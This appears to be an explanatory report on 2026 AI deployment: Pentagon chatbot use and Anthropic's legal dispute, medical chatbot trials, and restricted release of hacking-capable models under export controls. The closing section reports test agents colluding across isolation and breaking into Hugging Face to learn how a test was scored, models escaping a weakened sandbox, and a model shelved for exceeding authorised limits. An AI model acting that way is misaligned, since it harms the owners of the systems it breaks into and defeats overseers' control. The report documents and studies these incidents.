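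In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws but exempt those on child safety. Such a law would leave Adam's Law in force but might override SB 53.

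## Chatbots in the armed forces and in medicine, 2024–2026

While Congress did little about the chatbots that Americans used at home, the Pentagon began giving similar ones to its staff. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase. It kept its ban on using the models to develop weapons or hurt people, and explained that it was already working on cybersecurity with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. No law had changed, and OpenAI didn't need anyone's approval to remove the ban, because it had written the rule itself for a product open to everyone.

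In June 2024 the US Air Force opened its own experimental chatbot for staff, NIPRGPT. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude that year, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon had contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI), as Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

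### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its main portal for AI tools, on 9 December 2025. Staff saw a pop-up saying "I want YOU to use AI". At first the portal offered only a version of Google's Gemini. It passed one million users within two months, according to *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, published by the Department of War (a name the Department of Defense now also uses). Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it had 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, or about 57 per cent of the department's 3 million staff. Someone who logged in once may count as a user, so the figure does not show how much work staff do with the chatbots.

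All 1.7 million people had signed up before ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined the portal on 31 August, so ChatGPT's fame cannot explain why so many did. Free access and pressure from managers probably mattered more.

The idea of giving everyone, from clerks to infantry, a general-purpose chatbot seems to come from the consumer product. The Air Force named its chatbot after ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, the Pentagon would probably still have used language models to analyse intelligence, because it had been applying neural networks to drone video since 2017. It seems less likely that it would have offered a chatbot to three million people so soon.

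### Paperwork and targeting

GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified information. OpenAI expected staff to use ChatGPT to summarise policy documents, draft contracts and write checklists, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*. Staff can also use it to fill in travel forms, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon suggests that purchasing staff use Grok for market research, and also suggests using it to manage supply chains.

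Classified networks are used for more dangerous work, including mission planning and weapons targeting. In February 2026 Claude was the only leading chatbot available on them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. Harris and Cho list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's reported uses. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified networks.

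Built In reported that American forces used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They reportedly used it again later in the war with Iran. Neither report shows that Claude selected a target.

Unclassified work can be high-stakes, because a mistake in a supply plan can leave soldiers without ammunition. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that civilian AI is unusually easy to repurpose for war but can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. Their example is a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

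### What carries over from the public version

The Pentagon presents ChatGPT Mil's resemblance to the consumer product as an advantage. In announcing the tool, it promised "a familiar commercial experience", with the same features for chats, files, projects and custom versions that the public has (Department of War). The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* also mentions ChatGPT's familiarity. These sources document a link between consumer and military use, although nobody seems to have measured how much training time the familiarity saves.

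Staff also bring habits with them. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that one defence official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text. The official spoke before the launch, so the preference came from either early tests or the public versions. Offering several chatbots makes such habits less likely to tie the department to one supplier, which is close to what Collingridge recommended.

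The underlying models come from the same companies as the public ones and have had much the same training. Information flows mostly from the public products to the military ones, since OpenAI has promised not to train its models on what staff type into ChatGPT Mil.

Safety measures carry over less completely. The court order describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude and what happened to them in Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers that the Pentagon has used since March 2025.

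| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to follow human values and refuse some requests | Anthropic trains it to refuse less often in national-security work |
| Monitoring | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Rules out a long list of uses | Allows offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

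A usage policy works only if the developer can detect breaches and act on them. Chinese military researchers built an experimental system, ChatBIT, on Meta's downloadable Llama model when Meta's terms prohibited military use. Anthropic had a contract with its military customers, but it could not see what they asked Claude.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

The dispute over Claude's limits began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the office portal, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

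Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not think Claude was reliable enough to attack targets without human control. On surveillance, he argued that AI could be used to learn about Americans in ways that existing law had not anticipated, so surveillance could be wrong even if it was lawful.

On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to remove many of their usual limits for the Pentagon's unclassified portal, though The Decoder reports that OpenAI kept some safeguards.

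On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave him three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats contradict each other, because Hegseth would be treating Claude as a danger to the armed forces in one case and as essential to them in the other.

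Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and officials then ordered its products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

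### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it two to one on 25 September.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
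| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the government need to show bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld |

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeal judges thought the statute before them did not require malice. They did not dispute the California court's reading of the other law, or its view that Anthropic had acted without malice. The courts do disagree about free speech. Judge Rita Lin in California concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them, while the appeal court saw an ordinary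 contract dispute.

In practice the Pentagon needed only one of the two designations to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Contractors may use Claude for other work.

### Refusals by a civilian model

The D.C. Circuit relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused requests from government users. The agency researchers mentioned in Steptoe's summary were probably staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose difficulties in 2025 came up in both cases. According to the California court, Claude refused some prompts because the CDC was using the general commercial model, not Claude Gov. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

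If the agency was the CDC, refusals that Anthropic had trained into a model for ordinary customers helped exclude a different model from the armed forces. This is a rare case in which design choices for a civilian product affected a military one through a court. The court also cited a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation, and it might well have reached the same result without the refusals.

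Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, inferred from the refusals that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that a defence system might therefore "fail to engage" when needed (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The California court had found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on Pentagon work.

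Both descriptions can be partly true. Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery, and the government eventually dropped its claim that it could, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But Anthropic could train new refusals into the next model. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, so the dispute is partly about how much those tests can reveal.

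### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that an army needs to know in advance that its equipment will work. Testing cannot fully establish this. If 3,000 realistic requests produced no refusals, the true refusal rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, by the 3/n rule. A refusal during a missile attack could get people killed, while one in a travel office wastes a minute. Michael also testified that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested that the Pentagon could phone the company in real time to request an exception, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on.

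It is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Anthropic's best argument is that refusing a contract term does not make a company a security threat. The D.C. Circuit treated training a model to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" it, whatever the developer's motive (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on that reading all of them fit part of the definition. Anthropic differs in that it would not sign. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that is open about its restrictions.

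Anthropic's position looks stronger on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. That concession undermines the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic is unusually dangerous and supports Anthropic's view that no current model is ready to kill without supervision.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling extends a law about hostile foreigners to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). A week later 17 former security officials supported the request. They noted that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before completing the paperwork, and warned that it would discourage other developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk). On 18 November, with the request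 still pending, the government urged the court to deny it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### Did public support for Claude change anything?

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. Harris and Cho add that people reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon. In this case military policy affected a consumer market, the reverse of most earlier cases.

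The surge did not change the Pentagon's position. Hegseth signed the formal designation three days later. On 20 November Michael still called Anthropic "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two exceptions in the court record. Parts of the government resumed work with Anthropic in the spring, but they wanted Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, and the model's capabilities explain their interest better than public sympathy does.

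Customers may have had more influence on OpenAI. Within days of the backlash, it revised its agreement to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Its employees were also complaining, so the uninstalls may not have been the deciding factor.

Commercial success made it easier for Anthropic to refuse. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. That averages $100 million a year, about 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $14 billion in February. By May, annualised revenue had passed $47 billion. The Air Force had likewise been a small customer that Sony did not need. But the ban frightened off some contractors, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Much of its income comes from businesses, so app downloads did not protect it.

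### Patients and doctors start on their own

In medicine, individuals adopted chatbots before their institutions did. In February 2024 Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British family doctors and found that 20 per cent were using generative AI in their practice, most often ChatGPT. Of those, 29 per cent used it to write documents after appointments and 28 per cent asked it to suggest diagnoses. OpenAI had not designed ChatGPT for either task, and no regulator had approved it as a medical device.

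Some American doctors use OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers questions using medical journals. It carries advertising and is free to verified doctors, who can sign up without asking their hospital. It therefore spreads more like a consumer app than like a scanner that a hospital buys. The company claims that more than 40 per cent of American doctors use it daily, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure.

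Patients use chatbots on a much larger scale. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, which is over a quarter of the weekly users it had reported three months earlier. Such questions were rare in the Dutch survey, but OpenAI's figure includes diet and exercise and covers only ChatGPT users.

### Health versions and patient records

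On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate area of ChatGPT where American users can link their medical records and fitness app data. OpenAI says that it does not train its main models on these conversations and that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. A day later it announced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals, with Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai among the first customers. Anthropic followed within the week with Claude for Healthcare and also let users link their personal records to Claude.

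The consumer and hospital versions may use similar models, but the law treats them differently. The medical privacy law HIPAA binds hospitals and the suppliers that handle records for them, but generally not consumer apps to which patients send their own records. A blood test result can therefore lose most of its legal protection when a patient links it to a consumer chatbot instead of using the hospital's. If the app's owner went bankrupt, patients would face much the same uncertainty about their data as 23andMe's customers did.

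Hospitals could also get language models from companies whose software they already used. In April 2023 Microsoft and Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic patient records, announced that they would use GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages. Microsoft already owned Nuance, whose dictation software many doctors used. Since 2020 Nuance had also sold an "ambient scribe", which listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Even without ChatGPT, hospitals would almost certainly have bought better scribes.

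### Trials of medical chatbots

The largest test of chatbots as advisers to the public gave a discouraging result. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely condition and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

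Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, which was no better than the control group. Users often gave the chatbot too little information or failed to pick out the right suggestion from its answer. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The gap still shows why a high score on a medical exam is a poor guide to how much a chatbot helps patients.

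Soon after ChatGPT Health launched, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested it on invented written cases. In 52 per cent of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than doctors had. Because the cases were invented and some were chosen to be hard, the figure does not measure how often real patients receive such advice.

Results are better when a clinician stays in charge. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks a clinician's notes during an appointment and gives a red warning only for serious problems. It uses GPT-4o, which ChatGPT also used at the time. Their 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. But patients in the two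 groups did not differ significantly in how they felt afterwards, and OpenAI had an interest in a favourable result.

AI scribes have modest benefits. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in late 2025, 238 doctors used one of two products or neither. One product cut the time its users spent on notes by about 10 per cent compared with the control group, while the other made no clear difference.

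### Popularity or clinical evidence?

Most of this evidence came too late to explain the first wave of adoption. British doctors were using ChatGPT at work by early 2024, and Epic's plans date from April 2023. Kaiser Permanente, one of America's largest health systems, announced in August 2024 that it would offer a scribe to doctors at 40 hospitals, more than a year before the Los Angeles trial was published.

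Consumer popularity is the best explanation for patients' use of chatbots. Popularity and the time doctors lose to paperwork both help to explain doctors' private use. Popularity explains hospitals' use of AI scribes much less well, because scribes developed from dictation software and hospitals had their own reasons to buy them, including exhausted staff. Hospitals also ran small pilots before buying, so they had some evidence, though seldom from randomised trials.

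Trial evidence of benefit is strongest for tools that check or assist a clinician and weakest for chatbots that advise patients directly, yet these chatbots have by far the most users. American law permits this because a chatbot that its maker offers as general information usually does not need the approval that a diagnostic device does. OpenAI could therefore offer ChatGPT Health to the public without first showing in a trial that it improved users' health.

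## Restricted release of the most capable models in 2026

ChatGPT Health went straight to the public, but in 2026 AI developers gave some hacking abilities first to banks, cloud companies and security firms they had vetted. This practice is known as restricted release.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered these organisations up to $100 million in free use of the model so they could repair their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

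Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Its hacking skill comes from its ability to understand and change complex software, so it would be hard to train a model to have one without the other. By its launch, it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers.

The independent developer Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. InfoQ (2026) reported that some Reddit users suspected it was marketing and recalled that OpenAI had once held back GPT-2 as too dangerous. One difference is that a software company can check whether a reported flaw is real, whereas the harm people feared from GPT-2 was much harder to test.

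### One model, two sets of safeguards

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. It had recently announced places for about 150 more organisations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said that the two releases use the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards.

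When someone uses Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check the requests and answers for signs of danger. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Glasswing partners get the same model, under the name Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on. A developer can therefore set access by topic and by customer without training a new model.

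Classifiers make mistakes, so the developer has to choose which kind to make more often. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. At launch, they interrupted fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. If the share were exactly 5 per cent and 1 session in 10,000 came from an attacker, they would interrupt 50,000 in every million sessions, and at most 100 of those would involve an attacker. At least 499 in every 500 interruptions would therefore affect innocent users.

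Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way to defeat the safeguards and had not found one, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress in a short test. Anthropic said that perfect protection was probably impossible. It also began keeping all customers' data from these models for 30 days to help detect attacks that the classifiers missed.

### Eighteen days of export controls

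On 2 June President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before releasing them. Participation was voluntary, but on 12 June, three days after the launch, the government sent Anthropic a binding export control directive, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that it gave users access to the model's hacking abilities.

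The directive required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to either model. It applied both inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. An online service can often estimate a customer's country, but location does not distinguish a Canadian in Chicago from an American there. Many requests also come from other companies' software, which does not identify the person it is acting for. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for these companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that such automatic requests could also breach the rule. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, and the directive took effect immediately, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

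The two sides disagreed about how serious the reported weakness was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes it as giving access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) denies this and reports that many weaker models, including the downloadable Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other researchers who had the details could repeat the comparison.

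Some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview during the controls, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost it (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). On 26 June the government allowed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. There were more than 100 of these companies and institutions, according to The Business Times (2026, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*). Fable 5 remained under the controls, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

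The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

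Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed:

- government testers will get early access to important new models and their safeguards
- the company will tell officials promptly about serious misuse and ways round the safeguards
- it will provide staff and computing power for joint research
- it will help to write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

It also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but interrupted ordinary programming work more often. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for rating such weaknesses. The draft rates a weakness by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure.

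### Why the controls ended so quickly

The government took more than seven years to lift the key-length limit it had agreed with industry in 1992 for most consumer encryption, while Fable 5 was under control for 18 days. The encryption limits applied to a whole industry, whereas the 2026 directive applied to one company and the government could cancel it with another letter. Anthropic could also change the safeguards for every user within weeks, while a 1990s software company could not alter copies it had already sold.

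The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over such use. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but the controls ended before any ruling was reported.

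There is little sign that consumer demand ended the controls. Anthropic complained that the government was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but Lutnick's reported reasons all concerned security. Users could switch to Opus 4.8, which probably reduced the pressure. In June 2026 the government exempted a list of approved organisations but kept the mass-market product under control. This was closer to the earlier exceptions for banks and insurers than to the 2000 exemption, which covered encryption products because they sold widely. The controls would probably have ended soon even without public complaints, since officials wanted companies to use Mythos 5 for defence and Anthropic had accepted their conditions.

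Business customers had a clearer influence on the terms of use. Many disliked the 30-day data-retention rule, and in August OpenAI began offering a service that kept no data. In November Anthropic started letting businesses store the records on their own servers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. By then, Anthropic had listed the original policy as a risk to its success.

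The classifiers also became less intrusive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than the version before it. Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. If so, the change is an improvement, but pressure from customers also gives a company a reason to loosen its safeguards.

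### OpenAI's version

OpenAI also began to give some users more access than others. In late June it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request, a process Sam Altman said was not ideal. On 10 August it offered vetted cyber defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of a model the public already had, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

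OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first it placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI assigns that level to models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 1 September the company announced that only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the companies.

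| Model | Vetted users | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Never released |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June, fewer safeguards | The same day, more safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | June | Some weeks later |
| GPT-6 Astra | September, full cyber abilities | September, limited cyber abilities |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | November, fewer safeguards | The same day, more safeguards |

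Most of these launches only partly reverse the older order, in which the public got a technology before high-stakes users did. The public usually gets the general abilities at about the same time as vetted users, but may wait indefinitely for the dangerous ones. The older order still applies to ordinary office work. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September and had added it to its government service by 9 September.

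Restricted access has also widened. By December, public-sector security teams that passed Anthropic's checks could use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's cloud service for the American government (unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026)).

### Time for defenders to prepare

The main argument for restricted release is that defenders need time. Some Glasswing participants reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The participants counted the flaws themselves, and unwire.hk notes that Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many have been fixed. One participant, the contractor Booz Allen, said a single analyst had used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months.

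How much a lead is worth depends on how fast people install repairs. Suppose that half of the systems still at risk get the repair every h days, and that attackers can find the flaw L days after the repair comes out. The share of systems still exposed by then is

2^(−L/h).

Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that many organisations take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws. If half of the remaining exposed systems are fixed every 45 days, a 60-day lead for defenders leaves 40 per cent of systems exposed, and a 180-day lead leaves 6 per cent. Actual exposure may be higher, because one study cited in the editorial found that companies fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be using the year before. The editorial still favours giving access to more vetted defenders, partly because Google researchers found that hackers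 had exploited only about 0.2 per cent of newly disclosed flaws.

Defenders also need time to write a fix. In August researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most websites. They told its maintainers privately, and the fix took two months. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion article by a cybersecurity researcher, calls this close to the best case. Even so, Amazon detected someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before they were made public, and within days of publication attackers were breaking into systems in several countries.

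Finding flaws faster than people can fix them creates its own problems. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos had found. By 13 November, the year's count of published software flaws had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that the records do not show how many of these flaws AI found, and that the number needing urgent repair has grown much less.

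In the same month, failures at Microsoft, two banks, the NSA and the aviation authority disrupted services within six days of each other. Officials denied that the country was under attack, and most of the failures happened while someone was changing or repairing a system. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found a public link to an AI-discovered flaw only at the NSA, which was installing a repair. Hurried repairs could plausibly have caused some of the other failures too, but nobody has shown that they did.

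### Who gets access

Restricted release gives a few companies a large say in who can defend themselves. Project Glasswing at first had no Indian members, although Indian companies maintain software that people use worldwide. An Indian trade body reportedly complained, and Anthropic included India when it expanded the programme in June (The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026)). The export controls also worried European politicians, some of whom called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

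The companies also have a commercial interest in these decisions. According to Fortune, OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as an important source of revenue. A firm that sells the best defensive tools and decides who gets them has a reason to describe the danger in strong terms. The danger may still be real, but this incentive makes independent tests more important.

Independent scrutiny is harder when only vetted users can try a model. Ordinary users exposed faults in AI Dungeon and Bing's chatbot and posted the evidence publicly. Glasswing partners may be much better at finding technical faults, but they are also customers, and some have flaws of their own they do not want to publicise. Government institutes and research groups can provide some of the missing scrutiny. The UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined the model behind Fable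 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

### How long a restriction lasts

A developer can restrict only its own model, and anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. According to the article on the PHP flaws, open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models, and one can be expected to eventually find flaws just as serious. Its users would not have to pass a check or report what they found. No single figure for the lag is reliable, because an open model can match a closed one on simple tasks long before it does on hard ones. Kimi K2.7's success with the flaws in the Amazon report therefore does not show that it is as capable as Mythos 5.

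Public release may shorten the lag, because competitors can train a model on another model's answers, a process called distillation, and copy some of its abilities without its safeguards. A consumer product can therefore spread dangerous abilities even if its own users never manage to misuse them. Anthropic says distillation happens on an industrial scale, and that the protections it now uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data competitors collected by 90 to 99 per cent.

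If open models catch up with restricted ones within months, restrictions cannot keep dangerous abilities from attackers for long. But a short lag also gives defenders more reason to start early, provided they can repair systems in the time available.

### Danger before release

Vetting customers does not prevent harm that a model causes during development. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly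 to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI says that Astra took no part in the breach. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that the company still paused some training for two weeks and tightened its controls. The article also reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in a test of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better refusals protect against malicious users, but no malicious user was directing the agents in July.

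Anthropic measured a related problem by putting its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep them away from other systems, and setting them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the tasks, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. However, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic admits makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

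In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), it did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits during internal tests. Iterative deployment relies on early users to reveal problems, but OpenAI found this one before the public could use the model.
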